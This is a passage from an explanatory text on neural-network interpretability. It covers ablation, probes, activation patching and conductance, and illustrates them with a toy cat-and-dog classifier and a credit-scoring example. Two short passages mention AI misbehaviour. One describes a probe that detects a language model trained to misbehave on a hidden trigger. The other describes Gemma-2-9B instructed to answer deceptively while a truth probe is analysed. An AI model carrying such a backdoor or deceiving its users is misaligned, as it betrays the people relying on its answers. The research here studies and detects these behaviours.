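Ablation only shows how a finished network copes without a unit that was there throughout training. It can't show whether the network had to learn selective units in the first place. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, tested this by training networks to have more or less selectivity than they would normally learn. Training adjusts a network's weights to make a quantity called the loss as small as possible, and they added a term to it:

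loss = −Σ y_c · log(ŷ_c) − α · μSI

The sum is the usual loss for a classifier, where y_c is 1 if class c is correct and 0 if not, and ŷ_c is the probability the network gives that class. It is small when the correct class gets a high probability. The new term contains μSI, the average selectivity index of the units, and a number α that the researchers choose. When α is negative, selectivity increases the loss, so training reduces selectivity, and a positive α has the opposite effect. They left out the output layer, whose units have to be selective for the network to classify anything.

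They tried this on three convolutional networks. Tiny ImageNet is a smaller version of ImageNet.

| Network and pictures | Reduction in average selectivity | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | from 0.35 to 0.22 | rose from 51.6% to 53.6% |
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | from 0.35 to 0.12 | no significant change |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | by a factor of about 2.5 | none |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | by a factor of about 20 | fell by about 2 points |
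| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | by a factor of 5 | fell by 0.5 points |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | by a factor of 10 | fell by about 1 point |

Increasing selectivity was much worse. Even the smallest positive α tested significantly lowered ResNet18's accuracy, which fell to about 25% at α = 5.

A network could have a low penalty and still be selective if the selectivity were in combinations of units instead of single units. Suppose one unit has an activation of 5 on cats and 4 on dogs, and another has 4 on both. Their selectivities are only 0.11 and 0, but the difference between their activations is 1 on cats and 0 on dogs, so the difference has a selectivity of 1.

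Leavitt and Morcos checked for this in two ways. They searched each layer for the weighted combination of units with the highest selectivity, and found that its selectivity fell as the penalty grew stronger. They also compared networks using canonical correlation analysis, which ignores differences that come only from remixing the same information. Networks trained with the penalty resembled those trained without it less closely than they resembled each other, except at the smallest penalty in ResNet18. If the penalty had merely remixed the information, the two resemblances would have been equally close.

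The penalty therefore does seem to have removed selectivity. But in the last two convolutional layers, the best combination of units stayed about equally selective at every penalty strength. Both checks also cover only weighted sums of units, so they can't rule out selectivity that only a more complicated decoder would find.

These experiments provide good evidence that networks don't need highly selective hidden units to classify pictures well. They don't show whether a network that has learned selective units relies on them. For example, a network with the formula D = 3 − 2·h3 would give cats a score of 1 and dogs a score of −1, so the task doesn't require h1. But in the original example network, setting h1 to zero still changes the label of every cat. Similarly, another network might recognise youth hostels without a bed unit, but that wouldn't make the bed unit any less important in AlexNet.

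Selective units may also matter more during training than afterwards. In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) studied a 50-layer network as it trained on ImageNet. Selectivity rose sharply during the first epoch (one pass through the training images), then fell over the next few epochs in all but the last part of the network. A strong penalty on selectivity in the early and middle layers lowered final accuracy when applied from the start, but had little effect when introduced after one epoch.

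In the fully trained network, removing the most selective units first did less damage than removing units in random order, except in the last part of the network, where it did more. Ranadive and colleagues conclude that selective units in the earlier layers are remnants of early training. If so, such a unit could fit the name "cat" very well because of what the network was doing early in training, yet contribute little to the labels it gives now.

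### What to put in a unit's place

A removed unit still has to have some value. Most of these experiments set it to zero, but the results can depend heavily on the value chosen. In the example network, we could instead hold h1 at 2, its average over cats and dogs, or give it its activation on a randomly chosen picture, which is equally likely to be 1 or 3.

| Replacement for h1 | Cats labelled correctly | Dogs labelled correctly |
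|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | all |
| 2, its average | all | all |
| its value on a random picture | half | half |

When h1 is replaced with its average, h3 is enough to get every label right, but only just, because D is exactly 0 for dogs and 0 counts as "dog". All three replacements remove the information h1 carries about the picture, but they have completely different effects. Zero does the most damage to cats because h1 is never that low on any real picture, even of a dog. Setting h1 to zero therefore removes evidence for "cat" and also adds stronger evidence for "dog" than a picture of a dog would.

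In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) call these two effects deletion and spoofing. To measure deletion with as little spoofing as possible, they replace a component with the constant that does the least damage on average. No other replacement that ignores the input can do less damage, because a random replacement does the average damage of its possible values, which can't be lower than that of the best constant. For h1, any constant above 1 and no higher than 2 keeps every label correct.

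They tested this on GPT-2 small, an early language model, using sentences in which the model had to predict who was receiving something. The components they removed were attention heads, which move information between words, and whole blocks of neurons, both much larger than single units. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as setting the component to zero, 17.7% as much as substituting its value from a random input, and 33.0% as much as substituting its average. By this reasoning, nearly nine tenths of a typical component's apparent importance under zero ablation was due to spoofing.

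Setting units to zero sometimes does less damage than setting them to their average. Morcos and colleagues found this in their CIFAR-10 networks, which is why they used zero. A likely explanation is that many units in such networks are inactive on most pictures, so zero is a normal value for them and the average is not.

Optimal ablation also has a drawback for our purposes. It measures how well the network could perform without a component, not whether the component affected a label. Since h3 is sufficient on its own, optimal ablation makes h1 look dispensable, even though raising or lowering h1 on a given picture changes the picture's score and can change its label.

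In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) put all these replacements on a single scale. They pair each input with a similar one from the opposite class. The dose λ is 1 when a unit has its normal activation, −1 when it has the activation from the paired input, and 0 halfway between. For h1 on a cat image, λ is h1 − 2, so setting h1 to its average is a dose of 0, and setting it to zero is a dose of −2, well beyond the dog's dose of −1. In a real network, the same replacement gives a different dose for every pair of inputs, so setting a unit to zero does not fix the strength of the intervention.

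### Activations that no input produces

Even a replacement value that is normal for the unit can be abnormal in combination with the other units' values. In the example network, h1 is 1 whenever h3 is 2, and h1 is 3 whenever h3 is 1. If we set h1 to 1 on a cat image, where h3 is 1, each unit has an ordinary value, but no picture produces that pair.

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that combining unit values from different inputs almost unavoidably produces some activations that don't occur naturally. Suppose the natural activations of two units fill a disc of radius r. One input gives the first unit its highest value, and another gives the second unit its highest value. Combining those two values gives a point r√2 from the centre, outside the disc. The same happens for nearly every shape, except a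 box whose sides line up with the units' axes.

Some unnatural activations are harmless. For example, setting h2 to 1,000 has no effect downstream. Grant and colleagues call an intervention "pernicious" if it activates pathways the network doesn't normally use. Suppose the example network had another unit, h4, which computed 1 − h1, or zero if that was negative, and had a weight of 10 in the score. Since h1 is never below 1 on real pictures, h4 would be zero on all of them. But setting h1 to zero would raise h4 to 1 and add 10 to every score. D would then be 8 for cats and 6 for dogs, so the network would classify every dog as a cat. An experimenter would conclude that h1 was essential for recognising dogs, which is the reverse of the truth.

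Such a pathway is much harder to spot in a large network. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) describes a way to test detection methods. The researchers add to real models pathways that have no effect on a set of benchmark prompts, so they know which interventions are misleading and can score the methods on whether they find these interventions.

### Later layers that compensate

Removing part of a language model often does less damage than expected because later layers seem to make up for the loss. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports this compensation after the removal of whole layers. It was strongest when layer 23 of 32 was removed, where it explained 92% of the variation in how later layers changed. Removing these layers still affected the output, but much less than it would have without the compensation.

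*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found that a few neurons in a layer could often account for most of the layer's compensation. Many others changed slightly, in opposite directions, and these changes largely cancelled out.

This looks as though the network notices damage and repairs it. Ahmad and colleagues argue for a simpler explanation, which a variation on the example network can illustrate. Suppose h1 had a weight of 3, and a later unit c copied h1's activation and had a weight of −1:

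D = 3·h1 − c − 2·h3

This gives the same scores as the original formula. On a cat image, h1 adds 9 to the score and c subtracts 3. Setting h1 to zero also makes c zero, which removes the subtraction, so D falls by 6 instead of 9. c works exactly as it did before, even though the smaller drop can make it look as if c compensated for the loss of h1.

To look for such counterweights in real models, Ahmad and colleagues asked four language models to judge whether statements were true or false. In each model, they found one or two neurons that strongly influenced the verdict. Swapping these neurons' activations for those from the paired statement reduced the models' average preference for the correct answer by between 52.7% and 56.6%. A swap replaces evidence for the right answer with evidence for the wrong one, so neutralising the neurons would presumably have had a smaller effect, perhaps about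 half as large.

They then varied the dose given to these main neurons and measured how much other components, mostly in later layers, helped or hindered the verdict. For each component r, they fitted a straight line:

E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r · λ

Here E_r is how much the component supports the correct verdict, own_r is the part of that support that doesn't depend on the main neurons, and γ_r is how strongly the component responds to them. A component that switches on only after damage would give a flat line followed by a sudden rise. A counterweight would give a steady slope with a negative γ_r, because it supports the verdict more as the main neurons support it less.

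Of the 81 components that the main neurons could affect, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of these slopes were negative. The lines predicted results at intermediate doses fairly well, explaining between 65% and 91% of the variation, depending on the model. The researchers had chosen components whose weights linked them to words such as "true" and "false", so the proportion of counterweights may be quite different among other components. They also studied only one task, which had a one-word answer. But the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that these components act only after damage.

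If Ahmad and colleagues are right, this kind of compensation is a smaller problem for ablation than it first appears. In the variation above, the drop of 6 correctly measures h1's effect on the score through all routes. It is wrong only as a measure of the direct route, which contributes 9. Redundant copies are a more serious problem, because removing one may leave every label unchanged.

### Whether the scores reproduce

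A ranking of units by importance should stay roughly the same on new inputs. Mishra (2026), in *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, tested this on a small language model that writes out its reasoning before answering maths problems. The model has about 250,000 neurons. Mishra estimated how much removing neurons would worsen the model's predictions of its own reasoning, using two halves of the data separately, and compared the two rankings.

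| Neurons in each group | Rank correlation between the halves |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.059 |
| 3 | −0.366 |
| 30 | 0.367 |
| 100 | 0.781 |

For single neurons, the ranking from one half barely predicted the ranking from the other. Rankings became reproducible only for groups of about 100 neurons. A single neuron typically had an effect of 0.000024, about a quarter of the smallest effect the method could distinguish from rounding errors.

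Adding up the effects of removing single neurons didn't predict the effect of removing them together. In each of 50 groups of 100 neurons, the individual effects added up to a negative number, which would mean that removing the group should help the model, but removing the group hurt it in 45 of the 50 cases. Mishra takes this to mean that the effects of individual neurons cancel out.

Measurement error may be part of the explanation. The single-neuron scores came from a faster approximation to ablation. Its ranking of neurons had a correlation of only 0.65 with the ranking from true ablation, and it failed an accuracy check on individual neurons. If each score is smaller than the rounding error, even a slight bias could give the sum of 100 scores the wrong sign. The neuron results also come from a single family of models. They are good evidence that researchers can't rank single neurons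 this way, but weaker evidence about how the neurons interact.

*Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (2026) reports that setting one weight to zero in a large image classifier changes accuracy by little more than noise, so rankings based on such changes are more reliable for small networks.

Mishra's results can be reconciled with those of Ahmad and colleagues, who found one or two neurons with a large influence on a verdict. A few neurons can have large effects even if the typical neuron has almost none, and a correlation across a whole ranking depends mostly on the typical ones. The tasks also differ. Ahmad and colleagues compared hundreds of closely matched pairs of statements and looked at a single word of output, which makes a strong effect much easier to detect than in long passages of reasoning. A claim that a particular unit matters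 can therefore be sound, but only if the unit's score is well above the measurement error and holds up on inputs that weren't used to choose it.

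## Information a network holds but does not use

Ablation starts from a unit and measures its effect on the label. Researchers can also start from a piece of information, such as whether a picture shows a cat, and use a probe to look for it in the activations. The two methods can give different results. We built h2 to carry the class perfectly without affecting the label, but researchers have found similar cases in real networks.

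### Training and scoring a probe

A linear probe takes the activations h from one place in a network and computes

ŷ = g(Wh + b)

where W and b are numbers the probe learns, and g turns the result into probabilities if the property is a category. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the insides of networks, describe the usual procedure. Researchers run labelled inputs through the network, record the activations, and adjust W and b to reduce the probe's errors. The network's own weights don't change. The probe's score is its accuracy, ideally on inputs left out of its training.

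As we saw, a probe on h2 alone, such as h2 − 1, can classify every picture correctly. A probe that takes all three units as input has many ways to be right. Of those that give 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, the one with the smallest weights is

ŷ = (4·h1 + 4·h2 − 2·h3)/9 − 1

This probe gives h2 the same weight as h1 and twice the weight of h3. Someone who used these weights to judge how much the network relies on each unit would rank h2 joint first with h1, even though h2 has no effect on the output.

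### Control tasks

By 2019, researchers had trained probes to read many grammatical properties from language models with high accuracy. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, pointed out that a flexible probe might have learned the grammar by itself from the labelled examples. They tested this on ELMo, an early language model, using 45 part-of-speech tags.

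For comparison, a control task assigned a random tag to each word in the vocabulary and used that tag wherever the word appeared, so "cat" might always be tagged as a preposition. Because the tags were random, ELMo could not have learned them from its training text, and a probe could get them right only by recognising each word and memorising its tag.

| Probe | Accuracy on parts of speech | Accuracy on random tags | Difference |
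|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

Hewitt and Liang call the difference the probe's selectivity, which is unrelated to class selectivity. The three probes are almost equally accurate on real grammar, but the second could learn nearly any set of tags, so its accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo.

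Subtracting a probe's accuracy on the control task can also change which layer looks best. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but after the subtraction the second layer scored higher (31.4 points against 26.0). Each word's identity may be easier to read from the first layer, which could explain that layer's small advantage in accuracy.

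*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects to this method, arguing that there is no good reason to penalise a probe for memorising and that a simpler probe is more likely to misrepresent what the model has learned. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the method's assumption that activations can't contain the information for a random task. This objection seems right, since activations that identify a word contain everything a probe needs to look up the word's random tag.

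If we gave a large set of pictures random labels as a control task, a probe on h2 would be right about half the time, because its only input is a 2 or a 0. That is 50 points below its accuracy on the real classes, so h2 would pass. A control task can show that the probe's accuracy doesn't come entirely from its own learning, but it can't show that the network uses the information the probe found.

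### Removing what the probe reads

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, addressed this second problem by removing the information and watching what the model did without it. If w is the list of a probe's weights, the part of the activations that the probe reads lies along w, and one can subtract it:

h̃ = h − (h·w / |w|²) w

The rest of the network then runs on h̃ instead of h. In the example network, removing what the h2 probe reads sets h2 to zero, and no score changes. Removing what the three-unit probe reads turns a cat's activations (3, 2, 1) into a dog's (1, 0, 2) and leaves dogs' activations unchanged, so the network labels every picture "dog". The three-unit direction therefore affects the network's labels, even though h2, which supplies much of that direction, does not.

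One removal is often not enough. After we remove h2, a new probe can still predict the class from h1. Elazar and colleagues therefore trained a new probe after each removal, stopping when a probe did hardly better than always guessing the most common answer.

They applied this to the final layer of BERT, a language model that predicts words in a sentence. Before any removal, BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly.

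| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Word accuracy after removal | Word accuracy after removing as many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 kinds) | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Elazar and colleagues tested six properties and found no sign that those easier to decode mattered more to the network, though six is a small number for such a comparison. For example, a probe could identify phrase boundaries far more accurately than guessing, which would have been right about 59% of the time, but removing this information did not hurt the network's performance.

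BERT may still use phrase boundaries despite these results. Elazar and colleagues suggest that it may have used them in an earlier layer. The figures above also come from sentences in which BERT could see the word it had to predict. When the researchers hid that word, removing information about phrase starts and ends lowered accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 points respectively, somewhat more than removing random directions did.

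### Complete and selective removal

The result means little unless the removal takes out all the information about the property and nothing else. If some of that information remains, the network may keep using it, and the property will look unimportant. If the removal also takes out other information, the network may fail because of that loss instead.

The original method was not very selective. Elazar and colleagues removed 738 directions to erase grammatical relations, such as which word is the subject of a verb, and accuracy at predicting words fell to 7.1%. But removing 738 random directions lowered it to 12.3%. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the experiment with three of the properties. For two of them, including grammatical relations, the random removal did more damage than the targeted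 one.

Two other methods remove only one direction for each category, 41 in all for grammatical relations. Accuracy fell to 79.5% with one and 86.8% with the other, while random removal on the same scale had almost no effect. BERT seems to use grammatical relations, but removing them lowers accuracy by about 15 or 7 points, rather than the 85 that the repeat of the original method suggested.

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measured both requirements directly. BERT had to choose between "locks" and "lock" in sentences such as "the boy with the keys ___ the door". They changed the activations so that "boy" should register as plural, then checked the result with separately trained probes. Their formula for completeness is

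completeness = 1 − δ(P̂, P*)

where P̂ is the probabilities the probe gives for singular and plural after the change, P* is what it should give, and δ is the distance between them, from 0 to 1. For selectivity, they measured how far the probe's verdict on "keys" stayed the same.

The methods that scored better on one measure tended to score worse on the other, and none was reliable at every layer. Erasing a property was far less reliable than switching it to its opposite. These scores depend on probes too, so they miss any leftover information that the checking probe can't read.

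Even when a removal is perfect, unchanged behaviour doesn't prove that the network ignored the information. Barez and colleagues warn that the network may hold a second copy elsewhere, as with the two copies of h1.

### Activation patching

Activation patching replaces activations with ones from another prompt instead of erasing them. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain it with two prompts, "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The experimenter runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt, overwrites some of the activations with the saved ones, and checks whether the logit for "Paris" has risen relative to the logit for "Rome". Both prompts are English statements about where a landmark is, so the patch tests only the parts of the model that deal with which landmark it is. Setting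 the same activations to zero could also disturb how the model processes English or statements about location.

In the example network, we can patch one unit at a time between a cat picture and a dog picture.

| Unit patched | Cat picture with the dog's activation | Dog picture with the cat's activation |
|---|---|---|
| none | D = 4, "cat" | D = −2, "dog" |
| h1 | D = 0, "dog" | D = 2, "cat" |
| h2 | D = 4, "cat" | D = −2, "dog" |
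| h3 | D = 2, "cat" | D = 0, "dog" |

Patching h3 moves the score by 2 but never changes the label, although setting h3 to zero changed the label for dogs. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports that conclusions about real models can also depend on the choice of measure and on how researchers create the second input.

The result of a patch also depends on its direction. Suppose a model gives an answer only when components A and B are both active. Patching A alone into a run without the answer won't produce it, but patching either component out of a run with the answer will remove it. If either component is enough by itself, patching one in will produce the answer, and patching one out won't remove it. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore treat patching in as a test of what is sufficient for a behaviour and patching out as a test of what is necessary.

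### A network that counts objects

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, used probes and patches on the same network and found large disagreements between the two methods. The network was a vision transformer, which divides a picture into square patches and keeps a list of activations, called a token, for each one. An extra token, called CLS, collects information from the others, and the network computes its label from CLS. They trained the 12-layer network on pictures of 1 to 10 black squares and rectangles on an empty background until it counted the shapes without mistakes.

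For the patching experiment, the researchers took a picture of two objects, A and B, and removed B to make a second picture. The network output 2 for the first picture and 1 for the second. The researchers then copied tokens from one run into the same layer of the other.

In the early layers, copying B's token into the one-object picture changed the answer to 2. In the middle layers, copying the token for A, which was in both pictures, from the two-object picture into the one-object picture also changed the answer from 1 to 2, and the reverse copy changed it from 2 to 1. By that stage, A's token must have contained something about the rest of the picture. In the final layers, copying object tokens had no effect, and only copying CLS changed the answer.

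They also trained linear probes to read the total count from single tokens.

| Part of the network | Probe on object tokens | Patching object tokens | Probe on CLS | Patching CLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle layers | inaccurate but improving | changes the answer | rises above 90% | no effect |
| Final layers | above 90% | no effect | above 90% | changes the answer |

The late object tokens are much like h2. They contain the count, but the label comes from CLS, and the object tokens can't pass information to CLS after the last layer.

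Huang and Chang tentatively suggest that in the middle layers, attention, the mechanism that moves information between tokens, may still be copying information from the object tokens to CLS. A change to an object token would then affect the answer, while the copying would overwrite a change to CLS. By the final layers, the copying would have finished, so only changes to CLS would affect the answer. They did not test this account by intervening on the attention itself.

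The result for late object tokens is more convincing than the one for middle-layer tokens. A probe had to choose the exact count from ten possibilities, while a patch only had to move the answer from 1 to 2. A token could contain a rough signal for "more than one object" that was enough for the patch to work but not for the probe to find the exact count. Tests on pictures with more objects fit this explanation. When Huang and Chang removed three of four objects and patched in tokens from the original picture, the answer rose to 2 or 3 but never returned to 4.

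The probes may also have had too little data, since each token has 768 activations and there were only about 750 training pictures. The same patching pattern did appear in 20 pairs of pictures, but all 20 tests used the same network.

The mismatch also appears in larger models. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports that a probe had perfect accuracy at all 32 layers of Chameleon-7B, a model of text and images, but that changing a single layer had the largest effect at layer 5.

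### What the probe's weights leave out

When a probe fails the causal test, the network may still use the information, because the probe may have found the wrong direction. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (*Pretty Linear Liars*, 2026) trained probes to read people's birth years from the language model Llama-2-7B as it processed their names. They then patched activations from one person to another, but only along the direction the probe had found, and checked whether the predicted decade of birth moved towards the second person's.

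An ordinary probe, trained only to minimise its error, fitted the data best. Patching along its direction did not reduce the squared error in the predicted decade, which stayed at 13.7. A probe trained with a penalty on large weights fitted the data less well, but patching along its direction cut the error to 7.1, close to the 6.4 from a direction trained specifically to change the output.

A formula explains the difference. If one describes the activations by directions that vary independently, the probe's weight on each direction is

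weight = covariance with the birth year / (variance + λ/n)

where n is the number of examples and λ sets the strength of the penalty. When λ is zero, a direction that hardly varies can get a huge weight from a tiny chance correlation. A larger λ prevents this.

Testing the probes on new names would have revealed the ordinary probe's weakness in Llama, where its error rose sharply. But in a small transformer trained on an artificial task, the ordinary probe still did ten times better on new data than the penalised one, yet had almost no effect on the output. The successful probes had some advantage, because Emneby and colleagues chose λ by how well the patches worked. Still, someone who tried only the ordinary probe might have wrongly concluded that Llama doesn't use its information about birth years.

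A direction that affects the output can also contain parts that don't, like h2's share of the three-unit probe. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) looked for such parts in a probe that separates true statements from false ones in the language model Gemma-2-9B. The model was instructed to answer deceptively. The direction as a whole did affect the output, since removing it switched the model's answer between "True" and "False" for 18% of statements.

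They then broke the direction into 16,384 features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned set. They ranked the features by how closely each lined up with the probe, and again by how much a tiny change in each would shift the model's output toward one of the two answers. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings. That is far more than the one or so expected by chance, but most of the features the probe weighted heavily were not among those the output was most sensitive to.

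Removing features on both lists changed up to 27% of answers, compared with 6% for features high only on the probe's list and 1% for random features. These figures exaggerate the contrast, because the 27% comes from removing 54 shared features, while the 6% matches the paper's result for removing 16 probe features. Removing 16 shared features changed 13% of answers. When Tiwari and colleagues chose the features using half of the statements and tested sets of 28 on the other half, the figures were 12%, 8.5% and 1%.

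So the features that ranked high only on the probe's list were less influential, but not inert like h2. They shifted the probe's own output by 24%, compared with 5% for the shared features. The features that ranked highest for sensitivity alone changed only about 5% of answers, so neither list was a good guide by itself. A third method, which also accounted for how active each feature was, found 16 features that changed 17.6% of answers. Part of the problem was therefore that the first ranking used only the probe's weights, not the activations. All of these results come from one layer of one model.

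### What probes and patches can each establish

A probe can still show that information is present, or easier to read in one layer than another. Suppose a probe could read an applicant's ethnicity from SmartCredit's activations. The bank would have a good reason to investigate, but would not yet know whether that information had affected anyone's score. A failed probe would not rule out such an effect, because the activations could contain the information in a form the probe can't read.

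Sometimes it is enough that a network holds information, whether or not it uses it. Barez and colleagues describe a probe for a language model that researchers had trained to misbehave when its input contained a hidden trigger. Given one input with the trigger and one without, the probe scored the triggered one higher more than 99% of the time. A probe used as a warning system in this way doesn't need to read the activations that cause the misbehaviour.

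A detector does need to keep working on new data. Kadir, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?*, built detectors for prompts in which five language models had to look up a website's name or address. One detector for each model was based on the neuron whose removal did the most damage. Three of these five did worse than chance on data from a different source, while detectors that read whole attention heads still worked well. The neuron with the largest effect was also the one most informative about the kind of prompt in only one of the five models.

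Patching has the opposite weakness, since it can show that a state affects the answer without showing what the state contains. Huang and Chang note that a token might change the count because it carries reliable information about the number of objects or because it passes on some intermediate signal. Heimersheim and Nanda add that a patch gives information only about the difference between the two inputs, and only for inputs like those tested.

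In the example network, patching h1's activation from a picture of a cat on a sofa into a picture of a dog on grass changes the label to "cat", whether h1 responds to ears or to sofas. A better pair would be a cat and a dog on the same sofa. The patch would then change the label if h1 responds to ears, but not if it responds to sofas, because its activation would be the same in both pictures.

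## Tracing one decision through activations and weights

Lucie wanted to know how much her income, her late payments and her taste in films each counted towards her score. Patching one unit at a time can't fully answer this, because the effects of separate patches may not add up to the whole score. Some researchers therefore divide a single output among the units that produced it. A unit's contribution is the share that a method assigns to it.

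### Activation times weight

The division is easy for units that feed directly into the score. A unit's contribution is its activation multiplied by its outgoing weight.

| Unit | Contribution for a cat | Contribution for a dog | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 3 × 2 = 6 | 1 × 2 = 2 | 4 |
| h2 | 2 × 0 = 0 | 0 × 0 = 0 | 0 |
| h3 | 1 × (−2) = −2 | 2 × (−2) = −4 | 2 |
| Total (D) | 4 | −2 | 6 |

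A cat's score is 6 higher than a dog's. h1 contributes 4 of that difference and h3 contributes 2, while h2, the most selective unit, contributes nothing. The weights of h1 and h3 are the same size, but h1 contributes twice as much because its activation differs by 2 between cats and dogs, while h3's differs by only 1.

### Contributions in deeper layers

A neuron in the middle of SmartCredit affects the score through thousands of paths, so there is no single weight to multiply its activation by. The obvious substitute is the gradient, the rate at which the score changes when the neuron's activation changes slightly. The gradient takes all the paths into account, and it equals the weight for neurons that feed directly into the score.

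But a gradient only describes the effect of small changes. Suppose the score is the output of a unit that copies the activation of an earlier unit, y, up to a ceiling of 1. If y is 2, the score is 1, and without y it would be 0. Changing y slightly has no effect, so the gradient is zero, and multiplying it by the activation gives y a contribution of zero. The product can also be too large. If the later unit instead stays at 0 until y passes 1 and then outputs y − 1, a y of 1.1 produces a score of 0.1. The gradient is 1, so y's calculated contribution is 1.1, eleven times the score.

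Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, avoid both problems by following the score along a path. They start from a baseline input, such as a black image, and gradually fade in the real picture. They call the result the unit's conductance:

conductance of y = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂y) · (∂y/∂xᵢ) dα

Here xᵢ is a pixel of the picture, x′ᵢ is the same pixel in the baseline, F is the score, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the picture. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, proved that this is equal to a simpler formula:

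conductance of y = ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂y) · (dy/dα) dα

In practice, one takes a limited number of steps from the baseline to the picture, multiplies the change in y at each step by the gradient there, and adds the results. In the example with the ceiling, suppose y rises from 0 to 2 in four steps of 0.5. The gradient is 1 for the first two steps and 0 for the last two, so y's conductance is 0.5 + 0.5 + 0 + 0 = 1, which is the whole score.

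The conductances of all the units in a layer add up to F(x) − F(x′), the difference between the picture's score and the baseline's. This property, called completeness, makes it possible to say that a unit accounts for a third of a score. It applies to each layer separately, so adding contributions from two layers would count the same score twice.

Even with completeness, removing a unit may not lower the score by that unit's contribution. Suppose the score is the sum of two identical units, again capped at 1, and both units are at 1. From a baseline of 0 for both, each has a conductance of 0.5. Removing one leaves the score at 1, while removing both lowers it to 0. Conductance therefore gives some credit to redundant units that single ablations miss, but we can't use it to predict the effect of removing only some of them.

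Shrikumar and colleagues measured how large this error is in a digit classifier. They took the 10% of a layer's units whose activations differed most from the baseline, reset them to the baseline, and compared the change in the output with the sum of those units' contributions. In the second layer, the average error was about 256 for conductance and 255 for a single gradient multiplied by the difference in activation. DeepLIFT, an older method that replaces gradients with rules for comparing activations with the baseline, had an average error of 146. Conductance's use of a path made no improvement in this test, though Shrikumar and colleagues warn that a single gradient will do worse in most other situations. A disadvantage of DeepLIFT is that it can give different contributions in two networks that compute the same function.

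Dhamdhere and colleagues tested conductance on an image classifier with 5,484 units, using 100 ImageNet photographs. For each photograph, they removed units in order of conductance, highest first, until the label changed. This took 3.7 units on average, and more than ten for only three photographs. When they ranked units by an earlier measure, removing the top ten changed only five of the 100 labels. These results show that units with high conductance matter to a particular label, but not that four units are enough to explain it. ImageNet has many similar classes, so losing a little evidence may be enough to change the label from one breed of dog to another.

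They also removed each of the highest-ranked units individually and compared the drop in score with several measures. The correlation was 0.79 for conductance and 0.92 for activation times gradient. Dhamdhere and colleagues point out that this test favours the gradient, because removing one unit at a time is much like measuring a gradient. For activation alone, the correlation was 0.07, so the most active units on a picture are a very poor guide to what produced its label.

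### What depends on the baseline

The contributions for a cat in the example network change when the baseline changes.

| Baseline | D at the baseline | h1 | h2 | h3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every unit at zero | 0 | 6 | 0 | −2 | 4 |
| The average of a cat and a dog | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| A dog | −2 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 6 |

In every row, the contributions add up to the cat's score minus the baseline's. But h3 counts against "cat" in the first row and in favour of it in the other two, because it lowers the score compared with having no activation and raises it compared with the activation it would have on a dog. A statement such as "h3 counted against the label" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the baseline.

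The usual baseline for images, a black picture, is meant to contain no information. But if a pixel is black in the photograph too, then xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero, and the pixel adds nothing to any unit's conductance. In a photograph of a black cat on snow, only the snow and other non-black pixels would contribute, even if the network would have labeled a white cat differently.

Lucie's bank would face the same choice. Her two late payments may count against her compared with an applicant with none, but in her favour compared with an average applicant with four. Nothing inside SmartCredit determines which comparison a letter of refusal should use.

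### Units that contribute together

Thousands of contributions are not much easier to understand than thousands of activations. In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) therefore look for groups of units that tend to contribute together. Their method, CODEC, first computes every unit's contribution to the logit of the winning class, using a path from a baseline as above. They did this for 50,000 ImageNet photographs and selected layers of ResNet-50, a 50-layer image classifier. They then trained a sparse autoencoder on the positive contributions in each layer. Each feature it learned, which they call a mode, is a weighted set of units.

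At every layer, contributions were concentrated in fewer units than activations were, so many of the active units had little to do with the label. Contributions can also be negative, unlike activations in these layers, so a highly active unit may be lowering the score. In early layers, units with large positive contributions in some parts of a picture tended to have large negative ones in others. This tendency, which the activations alone would not have revealed, weakened in later layers.

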